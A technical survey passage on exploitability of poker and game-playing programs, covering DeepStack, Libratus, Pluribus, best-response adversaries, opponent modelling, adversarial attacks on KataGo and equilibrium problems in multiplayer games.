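DeepStack, a program by Moravčík and colleagues, computes a new strategy before every action instead of storing one for the whole game. It keeps only two lists between decisions. One gives the probability of each hand DeepStack might hold, given its past actions. The other gives a limit on the opponent's winnings for each hand the opponent might hold. When DeepStack acts, it updates both lists from the strategy it has just computed. When new public cards appear, it removes the hands that are now impossible from the first list and takes new limits for the second from its last solution.

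When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes neither list. The old limits still apply because a bet should not earn the opponent more than their hand was already worth against good play. DeepStack then solves from the actual pot and bet, whatever the bet's size, so it never has to translate the bet.

In the first two betting rounds, solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round. A neural network estimates what each hand is worth beyond that point. The value of a hand depends on what both players are likely to hold, so the network receives both probability lists along with the pot and the public cards. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on ten million random situations from the third round and another on one million from the second.

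They proved that if the network's error is below ε and each solution uses T iterations of CFR, exploitability is less than

k₁ · ε + k₂ / √T,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. However, the theorem assumes that the solver considers every legal action. To act within about five seconds, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and all-in for itself, and a similar list for the opponent's later actions. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the guarantee.

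Without it, the main evidence on the worst case comes from LBR, which had won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each of four competition programs. Moravčík and colleagues tried LBR against DeepStack in four settings, and it lost between 383 and 775 mbb/h in each. LBR lost 775 with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the setting that had done best against the program without merged hands. It lost 602 with 56 bet sizes only in the second round, where DeepStack depends most on its network.

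LBR no longer finds the large losses caused by merged hands and translation. But these results do not give an upper limit on exploitability. LBR had also lost to the program without merged hands when LBR used only that program's own bets, even though a full best response could beat the program. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that exploiting DeepStack would take a more sophisticated search.

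### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's (2018) program Libratus normally follows a stored blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, or earlier if the rest of the game is small enough, it re-solves what remains without merging any hands.

If the opponent then makes a bet that is missing from the current solution, Libratus adds the bet and solves the subgame that follows it. The new strategy is meant to hold each of the opponent's hands to what it could have earned from the best action already in the solution, so that the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unexpected size. Libratus repeats this each time the opponent makes another bet that the solution lacks, and Brown and Sandholm call the procedure nested subgame solving.

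They compared it with translation in a small poker game where the agent's model included two of the three legal bet sizes. The translation rule was Ganzfried and Sandholm's, the leading one at the time.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Translation | 1,465 |
| Nested solving in isolation | 148 |
| Nested solving with limits | 119 |

Even a carefully derived translation rule left the agent losing almost twice what a player loses by folding every hand in ordinary hold'em. Nested solving with limits reduced exploitability from that level by a factor of twelve. Most of the improvement in this test came from solving for the actual bet, since the isolated method, which has no limits, did almost as well. But an agent should not rely on the isolated method, because it did poorly in large two-round hold'em.

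Libratus sets its limits less cautiously than the original method. Strict limits never make the strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, but they tend to produce overly conservative strategies, so Libratus bases its limits on estimates of what the opponent could win against good play. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the re-solved subgames. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

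Libratus still rounds opponents' bets to sizes in its blueprint during the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint contains many sizes and the rounding errors are small. To reduce these errors further, it recorded which first-round bet sizes its opponents used most during its match against professionals. Each night it computed replies to some of the common sizes that were far from any in the blueprint and added them.

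Libratus also changes its own bet sizes from hand to hand, which forces opponents to keep adapting. The benefit is hard to see against another program. Libratus beat the 2016 champion, Baby Tartanian8, by 63 ± 28 mbb/h, and by 59 ± 28 when nested solving was restricted to bets in Baby Tartanian8's model.

### What search still leaves out

Re-solving corrects the agent's reply to a bet missing from its model only after the opponent has made it. When DeepStack decides whether to check, its solver assumes that the opponent will answer with one of a few bet sizes. An opponent with a stronger reply at another size can still profit from the check, however well DeepStack responds afterwards. Waugh and colleagues' Leduc experiments also found that restricting the opponent's bets in the model did far more damage than restricting the agent's own.

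A depth limit can also hide the opponent's options. In rock-paper-scissors written as a tree, suppose player 1's search stops after its own move and assumes that player 2 will then pick each hand a third of the time. Every move then appears to be worth 0, so always playing rock scores as well as choosing at random. DeepStack avoids this by making its estimates depend on both players' probabilities. Brown, Sandholm and Amos, in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, instead let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the depth limit. If these include always playing paper, always playing rock scores worse than choosing at random. This protects only against the strategies on the list, so the list is itself a kind of action abstraction.

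DeepStack's learned values also depend on simplifications. Moravčík and colleagues computed most of the network's training examples from games with only pot-size and all-in bets. The network also receives the players' possible hands sorted into 1,000 buckets, so the agent still merges hands when it estimates the future, though no longer when it considers its own cards. By the measure used in training, the network's average error on new situations was 0.026 of the pot for the third round and 0.034 for the second.

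### Choosing which moves to keep

Developers long picked bet sizes by hand. Sandholm describes the first automatic methods, which repeatedly adjusted the sizes in a model and solved it again. A later version provably finds the best sizes if the problem is convex, meaning that the search can't get stuck at an inferior solution. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) describes the difficulty as circular, because developers must leave out most actions to solve the game, but it is hard to know which actions matter without solving it. Their method therefore chooses which actions to include while solving the game.

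Even a designer who knew the best moves could not decide from that alone which moves to include in the model. Ganzfried and Sandholm found in their 2013 paper that an agent can perform better if its model includes suboptimal actions and excludes optimal ones. Moravčík and colleagues found something similar when they tested short lists of bets for DeepStack. They solved 100 random last-round situations with each list and compared the estimated hand values with those from a much larger solution that had nine bet options.

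| Bets considered | Decision points | Total absolute error (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Double pot, all-in | 48,000 | 64.8 |
| Half pot, all-in | 100,000 | 58.2 |
| Pot, all-in | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| All nine options | 555,000 | 18.1 |

The last row still has an error because the reference solution ran for four times as many iterations. Adding a half-pot bet to the pot-size and all-in bets doubled the size of the problem and increased the total error from 25.5 to 41.4, although the largest single error fell slightly. These errors are in estimated values, not exploitability, but they again show that a longer list of bets is not always better. In the LBR tests, changing the list of DeepStack's own first actions made no clear difference. LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb/h against all three lists, with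 margins of error above 200.

A search-based agent can use a different list of actions in each situation. Li, Fang and Huang (2024) argue in *RL-CFR* that fixed lists lead to suboptimal play. They use reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the actions, and CFR solves the resulting game. That game still leaves out some moves, so an opponent can look for situations where the program chose a poor list.

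Search-based agents from 2025 and 2026 handle omitted moves in different ways. LAMIR uses a network to predict the legal moves, so a wrong prediction could leave out a move by accident. The Pokémon agent in *PokaiTrainer* leaves moves out of the game it solves at each decision. The 2026 no-limit poker program of Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm uses learned mixtures of Gaussians, or overlapping bell curves. Such a mixture can in principle cover a continuous range of bet sizes, so the agent would not need a short list of its own bets.

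## What the adversary has to know

The definition of exploitability assumes an adversary who knows the agent's whole strategy before play begins and responds optimally. Most real adversaries know much less, and how much they can win depends on what they can find out. The table separates four kinds of adversary.

| What the adversary has | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| The full strategy | An exact best response, if the game is small enough to work through |
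| Queries: the agent's action probabilities in any situation the adversary chooses | A good response during play, by looking a few moves ahead |
| Knowledge of the simplification: which situations the model merges and which moves it lacks | Moves that the agent will misread, and a rough copy of the agent |
| Records of play | An estimate of the strategy that improves with more games |

### The full strategy and queries

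The exact figures for limit hold'em come from an adversary with the full strategy. No-limit hold'em is too large for an adversary to compute an exact best response, even with a complete copy of the strategy. The adversary can only look up the parts it needs, as LBR and the trained adversaries did in the earlier measurements.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) presents CDBR, a more general algorithm for using such access. CDBR looks a few actions ahead and assumes that the opponent follows its known strategy there. Beyond that, it replaces LBR's simple forecast with estimated values that assume good play by both sides. If these estimates are exact, CDBR always earns at least the game value. LBR has no such guarantee, and in Leduc hold'em it stopped making a profit against a strategy CFR had trained for only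 34 iterations.

The developer of Slumbot, a no-limit program, gave researchers its strategy. With query access to that strategy, CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h from Slumbot using only folds, calls, pot-size bets and all-in bets. That is more than twice what Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. LBR won 1,388 ± 150 with the same actions, and the trained adversary of Timbers and colleagues had won 1,259. Unlike that adversary, CDBR needs no new training for each opponent. A different version of Slumbot lost about 4,000 mbb/h to LBR in the 2016 tests.

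Because CDBR assumes good play beyond its search depth, it can miss mistakes that the opponent makes later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) shows this with a version of Battleships in which each player hides one single-square ship on a two-by-two board. The opponent always shoots at the top left corner last, so a player who hides the ship there is certain to win. CDBR earned only 0.25, the value of the game, when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead, but it found the winning placement when it looked three ahead.

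The 2025 algorithm, ABD, found it at every depth. At the limit of its search, ABD chooses from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game, and it estimates their results by playing sample games against the known opponent. In Leduc, ABD earned 2.3 and CDBR earned 1 against an opponent who folds to any first-round bet but never checks or folds once the public card is out. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the difference was small, with ABD earning 2.54 and CDBR 2.48. Both methods start from a ready-made model of the opponent. An adversary without query access would have to build that model first, and the model's errors would carry over into the response.

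### Knowing only the simplification

An adversary may know how developers built an agent without having access to it. Competitors often publish their methods, including how they group hands and which bet sizes they keep. This can be enough to exploit the agent if its weakness lies in the moves the simplified model leaves out. The opponent that won 13.5 big blinds per hand by betting just below and above a rounding threshold ignored its own cards and did not need to know the agent's strategy.

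Merged hands are harder to exploit this way, because the adversary also needs to know how the agent plays each group. It can try to copy the agent's strategy by solving the same abstract game, but that game may have many equilibria, and the adversary's solver may stop at a different point from the agent's. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) reports an experiment that indicates how close the copy has to be. Two of the researchers' limit hold'em programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same abstract game and the same solver and differed only in the number of iterations. The researchers trained a counter-strategy against each program and then tried it on the other.

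Against S1239, the counter-strategy built for it won 106 mbb/h and the one built for S1399 won 75. Against S1399, its own counter-strategy won 118 and the one built for S1239 won 91. A counter-strategy built for a close relative of the target therefore won 71% to 77% as much as one built for the target itself. But both counter-strategies lost to S2298, a third program made with the same solving method, by 32 and 46 mbb/h. The test is indirect because the researchers built both counter-strategies from observed play, not from a copy they had solved themselves.

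### Learning a strategy from observed hands

Johanson and colleagues built these counter-strategies without using the target's abstraction. They recorded the target's play and assigned each decision to a situation in an abstract game they had chosen. For each situation, they used the frequency of each action as its estimated probability. If a situation never appeared in the records, they assumed the target would call. They then computed a best response to this model within the abstract game.

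They typically used 5 million hands and found that 1 million could still give reasonable results. A person playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need 417 days to play a million hands, although a program could play them much faster. The recorded games were most useful when the target played against a program that called and raised with equal probability, because this drew the target into many different situations. They needed considerably more hands when the target played itself or a near-equilibrium program.

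The table gives the results in mbb/h. A60 and A80 were failed attempts to build exploitative programs, and the others aimed at equilibrium play. The averages cover matches against all seven targets and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program. The restricted responses are a safer kind of counter-strategy.

| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average | CFR5 against target |
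|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

Every best response won more from its target than CFR5 did. The learned counter-strategy won 137 mbb/h from PsOpti4, while nobody had previously won more than 75.

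### The risk to the exploiter

A counter-strategy gives up the protection of equilibrium play to exploit a particular opponent. For example, the best response to A60 won 2,170 mbb/h from A60 but lost 620 to CFR5, almost as much as a player who always folds. Even A60, a weak program, beat all the best responses trained on other programs. An adversary who has misjudged its opponent can therefore lose heavily, and an opponent who notices the attack can set a trap.

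Restricted Nash responses limit this risk. As in the later experiments of Bard and colleagues, the adversary trains against an opponent that follows the model with probability p and otherwise chooses its own strategy, and the adversary can't see which. At p = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. For the table, they chose p so that the response's exploitability was about 100 mbb/h within the abstract game. The restricted responses won between 1.6 and 7 times as much from their targets as CFR5 did, and all had positive averages.

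There is also a limit on the risk for any choice of p below 1. Let G be the amount above the game value v that the counter-strategy earns from the model, and let E be its own exploitability. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least v on either side of the coin, and the restricted response does at least as well overall. So

p · (v + G) + (1 − p) · (v − E) ≥ v,

which simplifies to

E ≤ G · p / (1 − p).

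The exploiter risks at most as much as it expects to win at p = 1/2, but up to nine times as much at p = 0.9. Milec and colleagues prove a similar bound for a version of CDBR that computes restricted responses during play, with extra terms for errors in the estimated values. In Leduc at p = 1/2, the exploitability of this version rarely reached a tenth of its gain. To keep the guarantee, this version has to include the earlier parts of the game in each new calculation, which is practical in poker but not in long games such as Stratego.

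G measures winnings against the model, which may differ from the real opponent. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested restricted responses against an overly aggressive limit hold'em program, varying the number of observed games. With fewer than 100,000 games, increasing p made the counter-strategy more exploitable and less profitable against the real program. Even with a million games, setting p too high reduced actual winnings while winnings against the model kept rising. Records of the program playing itself were useless because they did not cover situations it avoided.

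Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets a separate level of trust for each situation. If the records contain n decisions by the opponent in a situation, one version makes the opponent follow the model there with probability

P · min(n, 10) / 10,

where P is the maximum level of trust. Where there are no observations, the opponent is completely free, so the adversary prepares for the worst. This version gave useful results with any amount of data and with records of self-play. However, 100 or 1,000 games brought only a very small improvement over equilibrium play, so the method makes learning from few games safe but not very profitable.

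These experiments made the adversary's task easier by revealing both players' cards in every recorded game. In real poker, a player who folds normally keeps them hidden. But the adversary also used the same abstraction as its target, so it could not find losses that depend on telling apart hands the abstraction merges. It could win at most 28 mbb/h within that abstraction, while Orange, the Polaris strategy on which the target was modelled, was exploitable for 227 mbb/h in the full game.

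### Adapting within a session

An adversary can avoid most of the learning during play by preparing counter-strategies in advance. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses and a rule that gradually favours whichever has earned the most. In 1,000-hand matches against BluffBot and Monash, two independently developed programs it had not trained against, it won more than CFR5 did. When the program used four ordinary best responses instead, it did poorly against both opponents. A thousand hands are far too few to reconstruct a strategy, but they can be enough to choose a response to a common weakness.

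*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a neural network to make this adjustment itself. The network reads all the cards and actions it could observe in earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and weak scripted players, such as one that nearly always raises. Each training session lasted 100 hands.

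In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak players in its training set and 1.16 from twelve players outside it. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the same network, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. An equilibrium strategy won 0.41 and 0.53, so the network's entire advantage over equilibrium play against the new players came from seeing the earlier hands. The paper also lists what a best response would win from each player. Judging by the averages of those figures, AlphaExploitem captured about 72% of the available winnings from the first group and 60% from the second.

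Murgoci and colleagues also tested the network against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. But an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit the network's adjustments, so this result does not show that the network is safe. They did not report its exploitability against a best responder. The results are also weak evidence about agents trained on simplified models, because a player who folds 95% of the time reveals this within a few hands, while a weakness from merged hands may appear only in rare situations and only on average.

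### Can a real opponent reach the worst case?

In 2011, Johanson and colleagues doubted that a real opponent could win the full 135 mbb/h from Hyperborean.IRO, but they did not argue for this in detail. Their conclusion needs three premises: opponents do not have the complete strategy, they cannot reconstruct it from play, and they cannot win nearly as much without it.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how developers release the agent. PsOpti4 was sold as part of the poker program Poker Academy, and researchers had Slumbot's complete strategy. Anyone with a copy of an agent can play it for millions of hands and choose which cards are dealt. The premise is more plausible for an agent that stays on its operator's server and plays a limited number of games.

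The second premise is well supported if the adversary can only play ordinary matches. A million hands gave a reasonable model of a player in limit hold'em, but no-limit hold'em has far more situations, and opponents rarely see the cards that the agent folds. However, an adversary may not need a complete model, since responses prepared in advance worked within 1,000 hands.

The third premise is the weakest. In limit hold'em, best responses to learned models won 33 to 137 mbb/h from the programs in the table that CFR5 beat by 70 mbb/h or less, excluding the failed A80. A later program from the same university, Hyperborean 2008, was exploitable for 267 mbb/h. The gap fits the premise, although nobody had calculated the older programs' full-game exploitability. But in no-limit hold'em, knowing a rounding rule was enough to win thousands of mbb/h. So the 2011 conclusion is reasonable for the full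 135 mbb/h in limit hold'em, but it does not show that an adversary with partial knowledge can win only a little in other games.

### Professionals against Claudico and Libratus

Human professionals have tested two no-limit programs in long matches. The first was Claudico, a successor to Tartanian7, which had won the previous computer competition (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Claudico*). Four leading players each played 20,000 hands against it in April and May 2015. The organisers dealt the same hands to two professionals with the sides reversed, which reduced the effect of luck.

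The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 91.6 mbb/h with a big blind of 100 chips. Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips, Doug Polk 213,671 and Dong Kim 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482 (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* called the match a statistical draw because the difference was too small to prove that Claudico was the weaker player.

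Even if the lead was not just luck, it was far below what adversaries with query access have won from other programs. LBR won more than 4,600 mbb/h from the University of Alberta's 2014 program, about fifty times as much. The comparison is rough because Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico. The professionals also did not clearly improve as they saw more hands. They were about 458,000 chips ahead halfway through, so they won roughly 115 mbb/h in the first half and 69 in the second. This difference could also be due to chance.

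In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. They analysed its play between sessions and tried different bet sizes to find ones it handled badly. Libratus's model grew each night, so they could not rely on a weakness they had found the day before.

Libratus won 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/h, and all four professionals lost. It won almost a third of this total in the last four days. The match does not show how much these additions contributed, because Libratus also re-solved the later betting rounds during play. The match also does not show that Libratus had low exploitability, because the professionals had no access to its strategy, which kept changing while they studied it.

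### KataGo as a control case

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself under the real rules, with every legal move available. Go has no hidden information. If an adversary can exploit KataGo, the cause must be imperfect learning or limited search rather than a simplified game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It could query a fixed copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it does not play Go well in general. The adversary induces KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

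Developing the attack required query access to KataGo's network, but someone who knows the type of weakness can exploit it without that access. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. Without further training, the adversary also won a few percent of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

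*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and building a Go program with a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries won between 78% and 91% of their games against the defended programs. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

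## More than two players

Exploitability is measured relative to the game value, but a game with three or more players generally has no such value, even if the payoffs add up to zero.

### A coin game for three players

Three players each choose heads or tails in secret. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. Abou Risk and Szafron use the same game at half these stakes to show why an equilibrium strategy can fail with more than two players (*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, 2010).

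If everyone plays heads, a player who switches alone becomes the odd one out and loses 2, so all-heads is an equilibrium with a NashConv of 0, and so is all-tails. But an agent that has learned to play heads loses 2 per round, the worst payoff in the game, against two agents that have learned to play tails. All three agents are using equilibrium strategies, but the combination is not an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

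Flipping a fair coin is safer, but it guarantees only −1 on average. If the other two both play heads, the agent matches them half the time and loses 2 otherwise. No strategy guarantees more, because the other two can both choose the side the agent plays less often.

The minimax theorem fails here as well. The agent can guarantee itself −1 if it commits to a strategy first. If the other two players commit first and randomize independently, the agent always has a reply that earns at least 0 on average. The two values are equal, at −1, only if the other two can coordinate by secretly flipping a shared coin and both following it, because the agent then effectively faces a single opponent.

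In their paper on Pluribus, a six-player poker program, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate a problem with equilibrium play among more than two players. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one on their own are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Equilibria are also harder to find in multiplayer games, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to converge to one, though it still guarantees low average regret.

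### Replacements for exploitability

Researchers can replace exploitability with the loss against a coalition, the shortfall from an equal share, or NashConv. The table shows all three for strategies in the coin game.

| Strategy | NashConv if all three use it | Worst payoff against two opponents | Payoff against two coin flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Heads three quarters of the time | 0.75 | −1.5 | 0 |
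| Always heads | 0 | −2 | 0 |

NashConv is useful when a single adversary joins a table of identical agents. If the adversary gains g on average over all seats, the agents together lose g on average. But NashConv does not cover two players who change strategy together, or an agent that plays with agents that are not copies of itself. An agent that switches from playing heads three quarters of the time to always playing heads lowers its NashConv from 0.75 to 0, although its worst-case payoff falls from −1.5 to −2. The abstraction bounds for games with several players also limit only what one player can gain by deviating alone.

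The coalition measure treats all the other players as one opponent who tries to minimise the agent's payoff. The best payoff the agent can guarantee against them, −1 in the coin game, replaces the game value. By this measure, always playing heads falls short by 1 and flipping a coin by 0. The measure can be too pessimistic, because the other players usually pursue their own payoffs and may have no reason to cooperate. In card games, researchers must also decide whether the players in the coalition may show each other their cards. If they may, they act as a single player, and the usual best-response calculation works in small games. If not, each partner's best plan depends on the other's, so the calculation cannot pick their moves separately.

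Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, suggest using the agent's own worst-case payoff as the reference. Their algorithms start from a fixed strategy and try to exploit weak opponents without letting the expected payoff fall below that strategy's worst case. They developed the method for two players and think it could extend to more. This reference doesn't depend on a game value, but it can be very low. In the coin game, an agent whose starting strategy is to always play heads is guaranteed only −2, which every strategy meets. Jeary and Turrini acknowledge that what counts as optimal is still an open question, even in very small multiplayer games.

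An equal share is a natural baseline when players take each seat equally often. Identical players then average 0 in a zero-sum game, so an agent that averages less than 0 is doing worse than its opponents. This is easy to measure in matches, but the result depends on the opponents. For example, all three strategies in the table average exactly 0 against two coin flippers. If the opponents are instead those who do the agent the most harm, this becomes the coalition measure with a reference of 0, and no strategy for the coin game can guarantee an average of 0.

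### CFR in three-player poker

Abou Risk and Szafron tested whether CFR works with three players, where its guarantee doesn't hold. In three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards and a single bet of one chip, the players could gain an average of only 0.0017 antes per hand by deviating alone after 100 million iterations. In a three-player version of Leduc with eight cards, the average gain was 0.12, so CFR had not come close to an equilibrium. Later experiments with the same game, described below, got much closer.

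Three-player limit hold'em has about 10²⁴ game states, so Abou Risk and Szafron needed very coarse models. One agent sorted hands into two buckets per round, so it could tell only whether its hand was above or below average. Its model also allowed at most three bets in the last round instead of four. Another agent had 16 buckets per round but kept no record of which buckets its hand had been in earlier. They entered two versions of the 16-bucket agent, trained for 20 and 43 million iterations, in a tournament with the two-bucket agent, the 2008 competition winner Poki, and three players who ignored their cards. The table gives the results in mbb/h; a player who always folds loses 500.

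| Agent | Average against all pairs | Against one player who always raises and one who calls or raises at random |
|---|---|---|
| Two buckets | 530 | 734 |
| 16 buckets, both versions | 333 and 341 | −725 and −636 |
| Poki | 327 | −150 |

The agents with 16 buckets made money against every other pair, but against these two card-blind opponents they lost more than they would have by folding every hand. The two opponents were not cooperating or trying to exploit anyone, but a coalition could copy their play and win at least this much from the agents. The experiment does not show whether the loss came from merged hands, unfinished training or the presence of a third player. Coarseness alone cannot explain it, because the agent with the coarser card model won 734 mbb/h against the same two opponents.

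Abou Risk and Szafron also tried replacing part of the three-player strategy with two-player strategies once someone had folded. Between 66% and 70% of their agents' hands came down to two players before the first public cards appeared. CFR can solve the rest of such a hand in more detail as a two-player game, but the solver has to assume which cards the remaining players hold. In a second tournament without the card-blind players, this change improved the two-bucket agent's result from −47 to 8 mbb/h but reduced the 16-bucket agent's from 57 to 49. In the 2009 competition, the 16-bucket agent won both three-player events, and the version with the two-player strategies came second.

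They did not measure how much a best responder could win in three-player hold'em, because a single CFR run on the game took months and each of the three seats would need its own run. They added that the result would not show how strong an agent is against two arbitrary opponents.

### Shifting payoffs without leaving equilibrium

*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a family of equilibria in which one player's choice affects only the other two players' payoffs. Player 1 always checks at the start. Player 2 can then vary how often it bets with the two lowest cards, as long as it adjusts its play with better cards to match. The table shows the average payoffs in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand.

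| How often player 2 bets with weak cards | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| A quarter of the time | −3 | −2 | +5 |

Player 2's choice increases player 1's loss by half without reducing player 2's own payoff. Player 1 cannot prevent this by changing strategy, because both rows are equilibria. NashConv is 0 in both, so it does not show that player 2 can favour player 3. In repeated play, player 3 would have a reason to reward player 2 for this help. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom in an even smaller game when the pot is large enough, and noted that it could matter in repeated play.

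Combining strategies from different equilibria can shift the loss to player 2. In an example by Szafron and colleagues, player 2 uses a strategy from one part of the family and player 3 uses one from another. Player 1 then loses 2/96 of a chip and player 2 loses 3/96, though player 2 could recover the difference by switching strategies. Player 2 can avoid this risk by betting equally often with its two lowest cards. Player 3 can secure its best worst-case payoff by never betting the lowest card after two checks. These recommendations assume that everyone plays a strategy from the family, so they do not protect against arbitrary opponents.

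### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em using a simplified model and search. Brown and Sandholm computed its blueprint strategy with CFR in self-play, which took eight days on a 64-core server. The model allows between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation. It keeps all strategically different hands separate in the first round but groups them into 200 buckets in each later round. On average, a bucket contains 6,434 different combinations of private and public cards in the second round and about 12 million in the last.

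Pluribus mostly follows this blueprint in the first round. From the second round on, it searches for a better strategy before it acts. The search treats each hand in the current round separately but groups the hands in each later round into 500 buckets. If an opponent makes a bet that is not in the search model, Pluribus adds it and solves again from the start of the round.

Searching to the end of the hand would often take too long with several players, so Pluribus can stop earlier. At the depth limit, each remaining player chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often, respectively. The two-player method of Brown, Sandholm and Amos uses the same idea, but in Pluribus the searching player also chooses.

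The search, like solving in isolation, assumes that opponents have been playing the strategy Pluribus computed for them, so it has no guarantee against exploitation even in two-player games. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe search and accept the risk because careful versions of it tend to win more in matches than safe search does. Starting again from the beginning of the round reduces the risk because the solver then allows for opponents having changed strategy during that round. Pluribus also plays the last strategy CFR computed instead of the average. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could increase exploitability but argue that the strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice.

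Pluribus played two matches of 10,000 hands each. In the first, it faced five professionals in each hand, drawn from a group of 13, and won 48 mbb/h with a standard error of 25. In the second, two other professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost 32 mbb/h on average, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, although a two-sided 95% interval for the first would just include zero. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had been unclear whether the two-player techniques would reach the highest professional level with more players.

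Both matches compare Pluribus's results with an equal share, which in poker means breaking even. In the match against five copies, a sixth copy replayed the human's hands as a control, with an expected result of zero. Neither match tested Pluribus against a coalition. Brown and Sandholm asked the humans not to collude, which poker rules also forbid. The copies could not collude deliberately because they did not adapt or know who their opponents were.

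Nobody has published a worst-case figure for Pluribus. The game has no value to measure from, so researchers would first have to decide how many adversaries to allow and whether they could reveal their cards to each other. The game is also far too large for an exact best response. An adversary like LBR could still give a lower bound if researchers adapted its forecast to several opponents. Pluribus plays fast enough for such a test, taking about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself. It also computes its strategy for every hand it might hold, which LBR needs. However, Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money, so outside researchers cannot query the program.

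### Games that nearly split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, identify a kind of multiplayer game in which self-play does give a guarantee. They measure a strategy's vulnerability, which is the payoff it earns with its training partners minus the lowest payoff it can get against a chosen set of new opponents:

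Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min over s′ in S′ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s′).

If S′ contains all possible opponents, always playing heads in the coin game has a vulnerability of 2, and flipping a coin has a vulnerability of 1.

The guarantee covers games close to a constant-sum polymatrix game. In such a game, every pair of players plays a separate two-player game whose payoffs add up to a constant. Each player makes one choice that applies in all of its pair games and receives the sum of its payoffs. The other players gain nothing by coordinating against an agent's fixed strategy, because each can reduce the agent's payoff only through its own pair game with the agent.

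This structure is not enough to make an equilibrium strategy safe. In an example by MacQueen and Wright, player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. Each player who attacks a relaxed player 0 wins 1 from it. If only one of players 1 and 2 attacks player 0, the other wins 1 from that attacker. If they attack each other, neither gains anything. Player 0 relaxing while the other two attack each other is an equilibrium, because an attacker who switched to player 0 alone would win 1 from player 0 and lose 1 to the other attacker. If both switch, however, player 0 loses 2.

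MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition called subgame stability. A game is γ-subgame stable if, in every equilibrium, no player could gain more than γ in any one pair game by changing strategy for that pair game alone. In the example, γ is 1, because each attacker could gain 1 from player 0 if the other pair game did not matter.

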